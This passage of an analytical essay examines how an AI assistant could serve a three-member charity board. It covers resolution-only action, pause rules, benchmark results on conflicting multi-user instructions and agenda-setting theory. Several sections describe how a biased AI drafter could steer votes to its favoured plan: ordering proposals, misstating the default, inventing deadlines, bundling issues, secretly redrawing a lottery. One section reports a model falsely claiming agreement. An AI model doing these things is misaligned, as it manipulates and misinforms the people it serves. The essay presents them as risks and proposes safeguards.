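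It also helps if the members decide together how to check the assistant's work. In Gailmard's benchmark case, where the principals act as one, they order every audit whose total benefit to them justifies its cost. The charity could pass a resolution to appoint a reviewer and pay them from its funds. This will probably matter more with an AI assistant than with a human one. *Governing AI Agents* notes that a highly capable system is costly to monitor, especially if it works at superhuman speed and scale. A check could easily cost more than any one member is willing to bear.

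### An assistant that acts only on resolutions

A fairly simple design can combine these practices. The assistant answers questions and drafts motions for any member, but it needs a board resolution to spend money, sign contracts or write to people in the charity's name. When Ruth asks it to hire roofers, it replies that the board hasn't decided and offers to draft a motion.

Before acting on a resolution, the assistant checks that all three members had notice of the meeting, that at least two attended, that a majority voted in favour, and that no later resolution has replaced it. It also checks that the resolution's text covers the planned action. If any check fails, it tells all three members and waits.

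It would be unwise to leave all of this to a language model, which might accept forged minutes or an email falsely claiming that the board met last night. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks because, like any capable insider, they can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. He wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. For example, the charity's bank could require a resolution certified by the secretary before releasing money. That gives the secretary some power, so all the members should get the certified text before any money moves.

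The assistant then reports to all three members what it did and which resolution authorized it. Nadella also holds that audits shouldn't depend on the model under review. In the charity's case, the bank statements and the roofers' invoices should go straight to the members so that they can compare them with the assistant's account. Good records make checking easy, and Gailmard's problem is smallest when checking is very easy.

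Treating members equally is hard. Suppose Omar asks the assistant to help him draft a motion to replace repairs with new flats. If the assistant reports every request to all members, Omar may well use another chatbot instead. If it keeps his request private, it must also keep what he told it out of the draft that Lena asks for an hour later, which is difficult if it uses the same memory for both. Researchers have begun to test how current models handle several users at once.

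The AI can reasonably share facts and actions with every member and keep each member's drafts private until that member proposes them. If Ruth asks what a new roof costs, all three see the answer. There have to be exceptions, such as a tenant's complaint about Omar. Under North Carolina's rule, an organisation's lawyer may not pass on information about the work to individual directors unless the organisation has explicitly or implicitly authorised it. The charity's board would similarly have to decide which records each member can see.

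This design leaves the assistant with little power over what the board chooses, because it doesn't have to guess what the members want or weigh Ruth's reasons against Omar's. A member who votes insincerely can still change the result, but doesn't mislead the assistant about anyone's preferences, because the assistant doesn't try to infer them. Whoever calls the meetings and sets the agenda has more power, since the assistant gets no instructions on a matter until that person brings it to the board.

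### Who can stop it

Someone may need to stop the assistant halfway through a task, when there is no time for a meeting. Nadella compares the right to stop it to an emergency brake, and thinks "an authorized person" should always have it. A company can give that right to one person. No member of the charity's board has authority alone, so the board has to decide whether any one member can pause the assistant or two must agree.

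Suppose the assistant has begun sending tenants letters with the wrong rent, and each of the three members has an even chance of noticing in time, independently of the others. If any one member can pause the assistant, it will be paused in time 87.5% of the time. If two members must agree to pause it, that falls to 50%. Now suppose the assistant is doing nothing wrong, but each member has a 10% chance, again independently, of trying to pause it because they misunderstand something or dislike the plan. Good work is then interrupted 27% of the time if one member can pause the assistant, and about 3% of the time if two are needed.

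A two-member brake is more workable in practice because a member who notices a problem would phone the others, but the assistant might send every letter before anyone answers. The argument for letting one member stop the assistant is strongest when it works fast and its mistakes are hard to undo. Nadella's reasons for a brake, that the model might be wrong or compromised, apply whether or not the plan is good. Ruth and Omar can disagree about roofs and still both want to stop an assistant that is sending out the wrong rents.

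But Omar can use the same power to pause just because he lost the vote. If only he can lift the pause, he can veto anything the board decides. If a majority can lift it, he can only cause a delay, but near a deadline a delay can have the same effect as a veto. If the roofers' quote expires on Friday and the board next meets on Monday, a pause on Thursday will outlast the quote.

What happens when nobody acts also matters. A pause might last until a majority lifts it, or lapse after two days unless a majority extends it. When members are busy or away, the first rule favours Omar and the second favours the resolution he voted against.

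The best arrangement is probably to let any member pause the assistant briefly, once per resolution, with immediate notice to the others. Only a majority could extend the pause, cancel the task or switch the assistant off for good. Omar could still ruin a plan by pausing it just before a deadline, but the board can make that harder by leaving some slack in its dates. For a small board, this risk seems worth accepting so that the assistant can be stopped even when only one member is paying attention. The arrangement wouldn't work for a parliament with hundreds of members, since someone would nearly always want to pause something. A parliament would do better to give the power to a few named officers from different parties.

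Pausing work can itself cause harm. If the roofers have taken half the tiles off, the assistant should have them cover the exposed section before it sends them home. The assistant may also have passed work to other AI agents, and *Governing AI Agents* quotes a warning from Chan and colleagues that stopping an agent may require intervening on its subagents too.

### Slow meetings and valid cycles

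Between meetings, the assistant can do only what earlier resolutions allow. If the roofers double their price and the board doesn't meet for three weeks, the assistant may have to let the quote lapse, even if all three members would have paid. The board can prepare for this by approving a spending limit or letting the chair settle small matters, but this shifts decisions from the board to the assistant or the chair. A vague resolution also leaves more for the assistant to decide. Agency law offers a precedent for real emergencies. A human agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, but may appoint one without it when the agent can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. A similar exception would let the assistant hire someone to put a tarpaulin over a leaking roof, but not to replace the roof.

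Waiting for a formal decision also favors members who want to keep things as they are. The Texas House of Representatives needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum, and in August 2025 its Democratic members left the state to block a vote on new congressional districts, delaying it for about two weeks. An assistant that took instructions only from the chamber's formal decisions would have had to wait too, even though most members wanted to go ahead.

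Taking instructions only from formal decisions does not prevent a cycle. A charity's board that meets once a month can vote for repairs in January, lower rents in February, new flats in March and repairs again in April. Every meeting has proper notice, a quorum, a majority and accurate minutes, so the assistant verifies all four resolutions and carries them out. It behaves much like an assistant that obeys the latest message from any member, except that two members must now agree at a meeting to change its instructions.

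The slower pace does help. If the roofers can finish in three weeks, the board can't undo the repairs in February, whatever Omar and Lena prefer. But an assistant that can commit the whole grant within an hour of the vote makes almost any decision final, unless the board has rules for reconsidering before the money goes out. Without such rules, the winning plan may simply be the one the board voted on first.

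## How current models handle conflicting instructions from several users

An assistant that acts only on resolutions still deals with individual members all day. It has to keep Omar's request for a draft separate from Lena's and treat a resolution as outranking both. This is hard for current chat models, partly because developers designed them for conversations with one person.

### One user role and one score

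Developers train chat models on conversations with a few kinds of message. System or developer messages carry standing rules from whoever runs the product, user messages carry requests, and assistant messages are the model's replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that this format has no separate roles for different users. If Ruth, Omar and Lena share a chat, the software has to put all their messages in the single user role, perhaps with a name before each request. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested offered a role for each person.

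In training, a model first learns to imitate one good reply to each conversation. People then compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each possible reply a single score r. Usually, the estimated chance that people prefer reply y to reply z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. The chat model then learns to write replies that score well. If Ruth and Omar were among the people comparing replies, each reply would get one score even if they disagreed about it. Scores also put all replies in a single order, so they can't represent that a majority prefers lower rents to repairs, repairs to new flats and new flats to lower rents.

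### Developers' rules for several users

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then the user's (OpenAI, 2025). If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This makes sense for one person, who may ask for a hotel in Paris and then decide on Rome. But if three people at a charity give instructions in the same role, the rule treats their disagreement as a change of mind, and the assistant obeys whoever wrote last.

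Other parts of the document, however, direct the model to ask before doing anything costly when a user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, it should agree on a scope with the user, and only the original user or developer can approve a wider one. If Ruth has agreed on a scope for the repairs, a message from Omar might not be enough to authorise sending the money elsewhere. That depends on whether the model recognises Omar as a different user, which the format makes difficult.

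In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged", so the rule about later messages has probably survived. Mowshowitz also quotes a new warning against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. An assistant that broke the board's deadlock by working out what the board really wanted would be doing something very similar, with the added difficulty that the board may not want any one thing.

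Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models leaves more to the operator, the company or person who builds a product on the model. The operator can tell Claude how to prioritise different users, and can give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its resources. The charity could similarly let Ruth give instructions about buildings and Lena about rents. That would settle many everyday requests, but not the grant, which falls into both areas because it can fund only one plan.

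With either company's models, the board's rules would naturally go in the developer's or operator's instructions, which take priority over anything a member types. The charity could write there that the assistant may spend money only when a board resolution authorizes it. Whoever can edit those instructions then has more power over the assistant than any member does.

### Which instruction wins in practice

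Models don't reliably follow these rankings. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as five different ways to capitalise the same field name. The study kept the wording fixed and varied the instructions' order, roles and labels. It ran some models with step-by-step thinking both on and off, for a total of 26 set-ups, and used code to score almost 1.9 million replies.

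When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the set-up. When the instructions came in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 set-ups they followed the later one more often. These conflicts were between a user's request and a saved note, so the figures may differ for conflicts between named people. But if the pattern carries over, a programmer could give one member an advantage without knowing it. Software that lists members' requests alphabetically by name in one message would favour whoever's name comes first, and software that passes each message on as it arrives would often favour whoever wrote last.

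Putting the board's rules in the system message may not be enough to make a model follow them. In every set-up, Alibaba's Qwen models usually followed later instructions over a conflicting policy at the start of the conversation. Qwen3-14B followed the policy in 6% of conflicts with thinking off and 17% with thinking on. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and these models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. So a charity's assistant running on a Qwen model might still hire roofers because Ruth asked, even if its system message began with "act only on resolutions".

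Laddha and colleagues also searched the replies to two-way conflicts for phrases that flagged or hedged the conflict, and found them in at most 2.9% of replies from any set-up. For a board, this may matter more than which instruction the model followed. A secretary with contradictory orders from Ruth and Omar would almost certainly mention it. A keyword search can miss some warnings. Models may also flag conflicts more often when the stakes are higher, since even a person might not query the capitalisation of a field name, but the board shouldn't count on that.

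### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, specifically for assistants with several users. They describe the assistant's task as choosing the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

U₁(a) measures how well the action serves the first user, given that user's private information and level of authority. Someone outside the model sets the weight w₁. The assistant may choose only among actions that an explicit policy allows. When requests conflict, it may not favour a lower-ranking user over a higher-ranking one, and it may reveal private information only to those the policy authorises. These are hard limits, so if Ruth outranked Omar, no benefit to Omar could justify overriding her.

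The benchmark tests three special cases of this formula:

- **Following instructions.** Between two and ten users send requests, some of which conflict, and each user has an authority level from 1 for an intern to 10 for a top executive. The model has to choose which requests to accept and, in a separate set of 1,298 scenarios, carry them out.
- **Controlling access.** The model guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Some users try to get in by claiming false authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role.
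- **Scheduling a meeting.** The model has to find a time that every required person can make. In half of the 216 scenarios people state their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask.

For the choice of requests, the measure is an F1 score, which is twice the number of valid requests the model accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number that were valid. A model that accepts four requests, including two of the three valid ones, scores 4/7, or 57%. Execution accuracy is the share of checkable requirements, such as a word limit, that the reply meets. Access control has two scores, one for keeping secrets from unauthorised users (privacy) and one for giving authorised users what they ask for (utility). Here are five of the 26 models:

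| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |

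GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average of the 26 models. The best models are good at picking out the instructions that a stated ranking supports, but less good at carrying out instructions when users disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution accuracy fell from 94.2% when requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

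Conflict may not be the whole reason for the drop. Yang and colleagues checked this on four older models by showing them one user's request on its own. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw everyone's requests, it scored 91% in the compatible scenarios and 74% in the conflicting ones. When it saw only one user's request, it scored 87% and 67%. The gap didn't shrink, probably because the conflicting scenarios contain harder requests. But Qwen3-30B's 9-point gap disappeared when it saw only one user's request. Nobody ran this check on GPT-5.6 Sol, so it's unclear how much of its drop comes from the disagreement itself.

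The evidence on scheduling is clearer. In another check on the same four models, a single organiser answered for everyone, using the participants' calendars. With the same constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points for every model. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of several independent people. This favours treating the board as a collective principal, since an assistant that receives one resolution has less to track than one that gathers three members' views. The models also did worse with larger groups, in tests with up to 20 people, and a parliament has far more members than that.

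Absolute scores on scheduling deserve some caution because another language model played the users. When a weaker model played them, success fell by 3 to 28 points. The failures are still informative. In one, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30, a required participant replied that this was impossible, and the model announced that everyone had agreed. A board's assistant that made the same mistake might spend money the board had not agreed to spend.

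The privacy results are relevant to whether the assistant can keep one member's drafts private from another. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it failed to give authorised users what they asked for about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. A board's assistant may work for years, so it would be safer to keep each member's drafts in a separate store that the model can't open while working for somebody else.

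### Ranking the members

The first Muses-Bench scenario tests a design that a real group could adopt, in which the group ranks its members and the assistant obeys the highest-ranking one when their instructions conflict. If the charity ranks Ruth first, Omar second and Lena third, the grant goes to repairs, as Ruth wants. Omar's wishes count only where Ruth has no view, and Lena's only where neither Ruth nor Omar has one.

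On the grant, this works just like an assistant that obeys only Ruth, and Omar and Lena would have no reason to agree to it. They might accept taking turns instead. Ruth could rank first this year, Omar next year and Lena the year after, which would produce repairs, then new flats, then lower rents. Each year two of the three members would prefer some other plan, but because their preferences form a cycle, that is true whatever the board chooses. Taking turns works best when the decisions are about equally important. If one year's grant is ten times the usual size, the members will argue about who should rank first that year.

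Even with a fair rule, a model may apply its own ranking. In one variant of the instruction test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and stated in the prompt that titles didn't count. Three of the four models scored about the same as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. A model with this tendency might give extra weight to a member who signs messages as "chair", even if the chair has one vote like everybody else.

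Ranking kinds of decision is more useful than ranking people. In a parliament, authority descends from the constitution to statutes, resolutions of the chamber, committee requests and finally requests from individual members. The Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy benchmark, which Laddha and colleagues compare with their own, comes closest to this kind of ranking. It tags each instruction with one of up to twelve levels of authority, with two to five instructions in conflict at a time. More reasoning effort improves some models' accuracy on it.

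Laddha and colleagues ran a similar test with up to six numbered levels. With thinking off, the smallest Qwen 3 model followed the stated ranking about 51% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B about 94%. They could rule out that any model followed even a two-level ranking in 95% of usable replies. Even 95% would not be enough for an assistant with access to the bank account, because a 5% chance of error in each of 20 separate conflicts would give it a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong.

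Better instructions don't reliably help models handle conflicts between users. When Yang and colleagues added a verified register of who each user was and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's score rose by 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 6. When they instead removed lower-ranking users' requests before the model saw them, GPT-4o-mini gained 15 points and Qwen3-30B lost 5, though that drop could be due to chance. They suggest that removing requests can also remove context the model needs.

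Another approach is to leave the requests in and check the actions. CaMeL, a system that Yang and colleagues cite, moves checks on permissions and information flow outside the model. The bank's demand for a certified resolution is a check of this kind. It works even if the model treats Omar as the person in charge, because it doesn't depend on how well the model ranks its instructions. But it can't stop the model from giving Lena a misleading summary of what Ruth said, because a summary needs no permission.

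### Equal members in a cycle

None of the three Muses-Bench scenarios resembles the board's decision about the grant. A ranking determines the right answer in the first, and a list does in the second. The third gives the required participants equal weight, but the assistant succeeds by finding a time that suits all of them, whereas no plan for the grant suits Ruth, Omar and Lena alike. Yang and colleagues say they test compliance with explicit policies, "not general preference aggregation". Their scoring needs a correct answer to compare with, and when the preferences of equal members form a cycle, there isn't one unless the body has a procedure that supplies it.

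We could still learn a good deal from an experiment with no correct answer. Suppose we leave out the office refit and tell the model only that the three members are equal and how each ranks the other three plans. Each plan is then ranked first by one member, second by another and last by the third, so the rankings don't favour any plan or member. If the model picks one plan more often than the others, something else must be the cause, such as the order of the messages, the members' names or the model's own opinion of the plans.

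Twelve combinations of the three members' rankings produce a cycle, and their messages can arrive in six orders, which gives 72 versions of the prompt. An impartial model that had to choose would pick the first writer's favourite in a third of these versions, and the same goes for Ruth's favourite and for repairs. If the model picked the first writer's favourite in 60 versions, the order in which the software delivers messages would be determining the charity's decisions, whereas 60 picks for lower rents would indicate that the model's own politics were determining them. Laddha and colleagues note that results for pairs of conflicting instructions don't determine what a model does with three or more, so testing the members two at a time wouldn't be enough.

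The experimenters could then put the office refit back on the list. No member prefers it to repairs, but including it gives repairs the highest Borda score. A model that switched to repairs would be ranking the plans roughly by Borda count, whether or not anyone had asked it to.

The test should also let the model decline to choose. The most useful reply is probably that every plan would lose to another by two votes to one, that the board needs to decide how to settle it, and that the assistant will spend nothing in the meantime. But a model could learn to give that reply to every disagreement, much as some models that keep secrets well also turn away many authorised users. So the test also needs cases where one plan beats each of the others, to check whether the model can find and report it correctly.

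A last variation would run over several rounds. After the model starts on repairs, Omar and Lena ask for lower rents, then Ruth and Omar ask for new flats, and so on round the cycle. The experimenters would record how many times the model changed course before telling the members that their requests were going in a circle, and how much of the grant it had spent by then.

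## The power of whoever drafts the proposals

An assistant that acts only on a board's resolutions still helps to produce them. It lists the options, drafts the motions and, if the members are busy, suggests an order for the votes. Anyone who decides which proposals come to a vote, and in what order, is an agenda setter. If the board's majorities cycle, the agenda setter can often determine the result, even without preferring any outcome.

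### Three orders of voting

Suppose the board drops the office refit and votes on the other three plans in two steps, first between two of them and then between the winner and the third. It can do this in three ways:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members don't look ahead | Winner if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (repairs) or B (new flats) | Winner or C | C (lower rents) | B (new flats) |
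| B (new flats) or C (lower rents) | Winner or A | A (repairs) | C (lower rents) |
| A (repairs) or C (lower rents) | Winner or B | B (new flats) | A (repairs) |

In the first row, Ruth and Lena choose repairs over new flats, and then Omar and Lena choose lower rents over repairs. When members don't look ahead, the last plan to enter wins because it is paired with the only plan it can beat.

If Ruth looks ahead, she sees that repairs would lose to lower rents in the next round, and she likes lower rents least. New flats would beat lower rents, so she votes with Omar for new flats in the first round, even though she prefers repairs. Looking ahead changes which order produces which plan, but each plan still wins under some order.

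The assistant has to list the plans in some order, and even an order that isn't based on any opinion about housing can decide the result. Suppose members vote without considering later votes. If the assistant orders the plans by the letters A, B and C, the board lowers the rents, but if it orders them alphabetically by name (lower rents, new flats, repairs), the board does the repairs.

### A biased assistant with a fixed list

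Now suppose the office is an option again, and the assistant is biased towards the office first, then new flats, then lower rents, and repairs last. The bias might come from its training or from an instruction its developer wrote for other customers. Repairs are the default, which stays in force if no proposal passes.

If the members don't look ahead, the assistant can propose lower rents, then new flats, then the office, and a majority will pass each one. The same chain of votes took the board from repairs to the office when the assistant obeyed every new majority.

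The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that members who look ahead can prevent this if the assistant must announce all its proposals in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues explain in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023) that the assistant can then get a plan adopted only if it beats the default or beats another plan that does. This is the test for the uncovered set, applied only to the default, and the office fails it against repairs.

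With the list above, Omar and Lena would pass lower rents and then vote down new flats, knowing that new flats would lose to the office in the last round. They would then vote down the office too, so the board would end up with lower rents. The assistant does better by announcing new flats first and lower rents second. If new flats fail, lower rents will beat repairs, so Ruth and Omar pass new flats and then vote down lower rents. New flats are the assistant's second choice, and no fixed list of this kind can get the board to choose the office.

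This protection depends on the type of agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* pointed out in 1987 that Congress often uses other types, and that allowing for them increases the setter's influence even over strategic voters. Suppose the charity votes on the plans one at a time, in the order office, new flats, lower rents, and adopts the first that passes. Lower rents would beat repairs in a third vote. Ruth and Omar prefer new flats to lower rents, so new flats would pass in a second vote. Ruth and Lena foresee this and prefer the office to new flats, so they adopt the office, the plan the assistant is biased towards, in the first vote. Without this foresight, the members would have compared each plan only with repairs, rejected the office unanimously, rejected new flats and adopted lower rents.

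### Adapting each proposal to the last vote

An assistant would normally draft its next proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Ali and colleagues study an agenda setter who can do this but cannot commit to future proposals. The members look ahead and know everyone's rankings, and everybody knows which round is the last. In each round, the setter can propose the plan it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current one.

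We can solve this by working backward from the last round. The table gives the final result for each possible plan in force and number of rounds left.

| Plan now in force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (repairs) | Lower rents | New flats | Office |
| C (lower rents) | New flats | Office | Office |
| B (new flats) | Office | Office | Office |
| D (office) | Office | Office | Office |

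With one round left, members have no later votes to think about, so the assistant can replace repairs only with lower rents. With two rounds left, it again proposes lower rents. If the proposal passes, new flats will replace lower rents in the last round. If it fails, the assistant will propose lower rents again and they will pass. The members are really choosing between new flats and lower rents, and Ruth and Omar vote yes because they prefer new flats.

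In the first of three rounds, the same proposal is in effect a choice between the office and new flats, because lower rents would lead to the office and keeping repairs would lead to new flats. Ruth and Lena prefer the office, so they vote for lower rents, then for new flats, then for the office. In the second round, Lena votes for her last choice over her first because, if she defended lower rents, Ruth and Omar would replace them with new flats in the final round.

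Ruth and Lena would both be better off if they refused every proposal and kept the repairs. But in the last round, Lena would be tempted to join Omar and pass lower rents, and in the model nobody can make a binding promise. The model therefore shows what an agenda setter can do to members who each vote sensibly on their own. Members of a real board who trust each other, or who have to work together again next year, might keep a pact to refuse every proposal.

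The assistant could also propose the office straight away. Ruth and Lena would pass it, because rejecting it would lead to new flats. The minutes would record a single two-to-one vote to replace repairs with the office, which everyone likes less. An auditor looking for suspicious swings between plans wouldn't find any.

### When the setter gets its way

Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. The simplest form of their main theorem assumes a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's ranking. When the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one, the setter gets its favourite from every possible default if and only if the choice is manipulable.

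For the charity's four plans, three rounds are enough. The assistant could rank the plans in 24 ways, and 10 of these make the choice manipulable. The 10 include Ruth's, Omar's and Lena's rankings, so an assistant that had absorbed one member's views could deliver that member's first choice. Of the six rankings that put the office first, only the one above makes the choice manipulable. If the assistant ranked the office first and repairs second, for example, it would have no reason to propose lower rents in the last round, so the members could safely refuse everything and keep the repairs.

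A program can avoid that limit because its developer can fix in advance what it will propose after each result. Ali and colleagues note that a setter who can commit in this way gets its favourite among all the options that some chain of majority votes can reach from the default. On the charity's board, such a chain connects every plan to every other. A script that proposed lower rents whenever repairs were in force, new flats after lower rents, and the office refit after new flats would end with the office refit. The members could still vote this way after reading the code, and the script would need no preferences.

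### Deadlines, bundled issues and vetoes

The first row of the table also shows how extra rounds help the biased assistant. With one proposal it gets lower rents, with two it gets new flats, and with three it gets the office. This depends on a known last round, in which the setter can make an offer that nobody can revisit. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter without a natural deadline would gain by inventing an excuse for one. So if an assistant reports that the roofers' quote expires on Friday, the members should check with the roofers, even though the report may be true.

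Bundling issues helps the setter too. If the board is choosing a point on one scale, such as the size of a rent cut, the setter can't improve on any point between the median member's favourite and its own. With two scales, if the setter's favourite lies outside the area between the members' favourites, there are still other points it can't improve on. With three or more, in the standard model where everyone prefers points closer to their own favourite, the setter can almost always improve on every point except its favourite. That holds even if the members nearly agree and the setter's favourite is far from all of theirs. An assistant that combined rents and repairs with the size of the cash reserve in one budget motion could gain a good deal of power even if the reserve was already the size it favoured, provided the members disagreed about that size.

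Money that the board can move between members' projects has the same effect. Suppose the default splits £90,000 equally among three projects, one for each member, and the assistant is biased towards spending the money on its own upgrade. It could offer two members a pound more each for their projects and take the third member's share for the upgrade. It could then take a second member's share with the support of the other two, and take the last share in the same way. Members can't stop this even if they look ahead. Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

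The result for shared money covers every voting rule that gives no single member a veto. Giving one member a veto would stop the assistant from getting the office refit, but that member would then get their own first choice. If only Ruth had a veto, repairs would stay, because she would block lower rents. If only Omar had one, the biased assistant would end up with new flats, and if only Lena had one, with lower rents.

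### One offer, take it or leave it

Even a single proposal on a single scale can give the setter an advantage. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this case in 1978. In their model, the setter makes one offer, which voters can only accept or reject.

In the rent cut example, Ruth wants 5%, Omar 10% and Lena 20%. Suppose rents stay as they are if the proposal fails, and each member prefers whichever figure is closer to their own. Omar will accept any cut under 20%, because it is closer to 10% than no cut is. Lena will accept any cut under 40%, but Ruth will accept only a cut under 10%. An assistant biased towards large cuts can therefore propose 19% and win with Omar's and Lena's votes, although 10% would beat 19% if someone proposed it.

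The drafter's power depends on how bad the default is for the median member. If rejecting a proposal means an 8% cut, Omar will accept nothing above 12%. If the default is 10%, no other figure can pass. If the default is 8% but an assistant wrongly tells the board that rejection means no cut, it could get 19% passed instead of just under 12%. Members need to know what happens if they vote no, preferably from someone other than the drafter.

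*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) uses a similar model in which the voters have information that the setter learns about only from their votes. An assistant that has helped Omar draft his emails may already have a good idea of the highest figure he will accept.

### Evidence from committees and from AI facilitators

Charles Plott and Michael Levine became interested in testing agenda control partly because of a flying club they belonged to. The club planned to choose its aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting, after earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Plott and Levine had opinions about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) suggested that in some circumstances controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision, though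 they did not yet know how broad those circumstances were.

In a later laboratory experiment, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of separate proposals, each of which could pass or fail (*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*). Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals. Chairs who controlled the order arranged it to suit themselves, and the others did little to punish them, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. In the charity's two-step vote, by contrast, the advantage can lie in going last, so a general rule such as "always put the assistant's suggestion first" wouldn't make an agenda safe.

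Evidence from Congress supports the same conclusion. Ali and colleagues cite findings that committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy and that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority.

Recent experiments with AI have mostly concerned discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups had ten minutes to discuss a decision with a language model as facilitator, which was not allowed to recommend an option. The model mainly affected what information came up, without changing how the group used it. Influencing what comes up is still a form of agenda power, since a board can't choose a plan that nobody mentions. The model also encouraged more balanced discussion of all the options, which the study suggests may be a poor use of time when some are clearly worse than others. On the charity's board, giving every plan equal time would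 keep the office refit under consideration.

An AI's arguments seem to affect a group's decision less than control of the options would. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 96 people in Korea into groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups an AI argued against the emerging consensus, and in others it passed on the junior's views in its own messages. The decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions, including groups with no AI. This isn't surprising, since the seniors outnumbered the junior three to one and the AI had no say over which options the group chose between.

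The seniors also discounted messages they thought an AI had written. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they believed were AI, though the gap narrowed when AI agents made up a larger share of the group. A board might be equally sceptical of an assistant's opinions but not think to question the list of options it drew up.

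An assistant's timing also gives it some influence. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) has a language model score, from 0 to 100, how useful it would be at that moment to summarise a three-person discussion, prompt quiet members or challenge the consensus. The model's instructions lower the score for a summary if the group has had one in the last five messages. This rule is sensible, but if members vote soon after the latest summary, the points it included will be fresh in their minds.

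A single line of instructions can bias background material. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a pro-life bias in contextual claims written by Grok, xAI's chatbot, by removing its guidelines one at a time. Removing one guideline left the bias no longer statistically significant, while removing any of the others made no significant difference. Drafting can also shift the balance between views without such an instruction. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that when a system that writes compromise statements revised its first drafts in response to people's criticism, it tended to give minority views too much weight.

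### Testing the safeguards

Letting the members make proposals themselves is worthwhile because it takes power from the assistant, but much of that power goes to whoever proposes last. Suppose each member proposes once, in turn, and any plan that passes replaces the one in force. If repairs are the starting plan and everyone looks ahead, the last member to propose gets their first choice in all six possible orders. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo prove a broader result of this kind. In decisions about who gets what, the last proposer is effectively a dictator if enough people have a chance to propose.

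Publishing the order of proposers in advance can give the first proposer more power. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, Ali, Bernheim and Fan find that in a broad class of bargaining games, the first proposer takes everything if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead. A member who knows he won't propose next has less to gain by holding out for a better deal. The charity could avoid this by drawing each proposer's name only when the round begins.

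Drawing the order of the votes by lot works well for the three plans in the cycle, because each then has a one-in-three chance of winning. It works less well when the office is added as a fourth plan. If the plans enter one after another and members vote for the one they prefer each time, there are 12 possible orders. Lower rents win in five of them, repairs and new flats in three each, and the office in one. Someone other than the assistant should make the draw, since a biased program could secretly redraw until it got the order it was biased towards.

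The assistant could show the members the results of all six two-way votes before anyone makes a proposal. They would see that everyone ranks repairs above the office, and could remove the office from the options. They would also see the cycle, so nobody could present the eventual winner as the plan a majority prefers to each of the others. But the members in Ali and colleagues' model already know all this, and that knowledge doesn't protect them. Without the office, the same assistant could still get new flats in two rounds. Transparency helps most against an assistant that knows more than the members do, which may well be the usual case.

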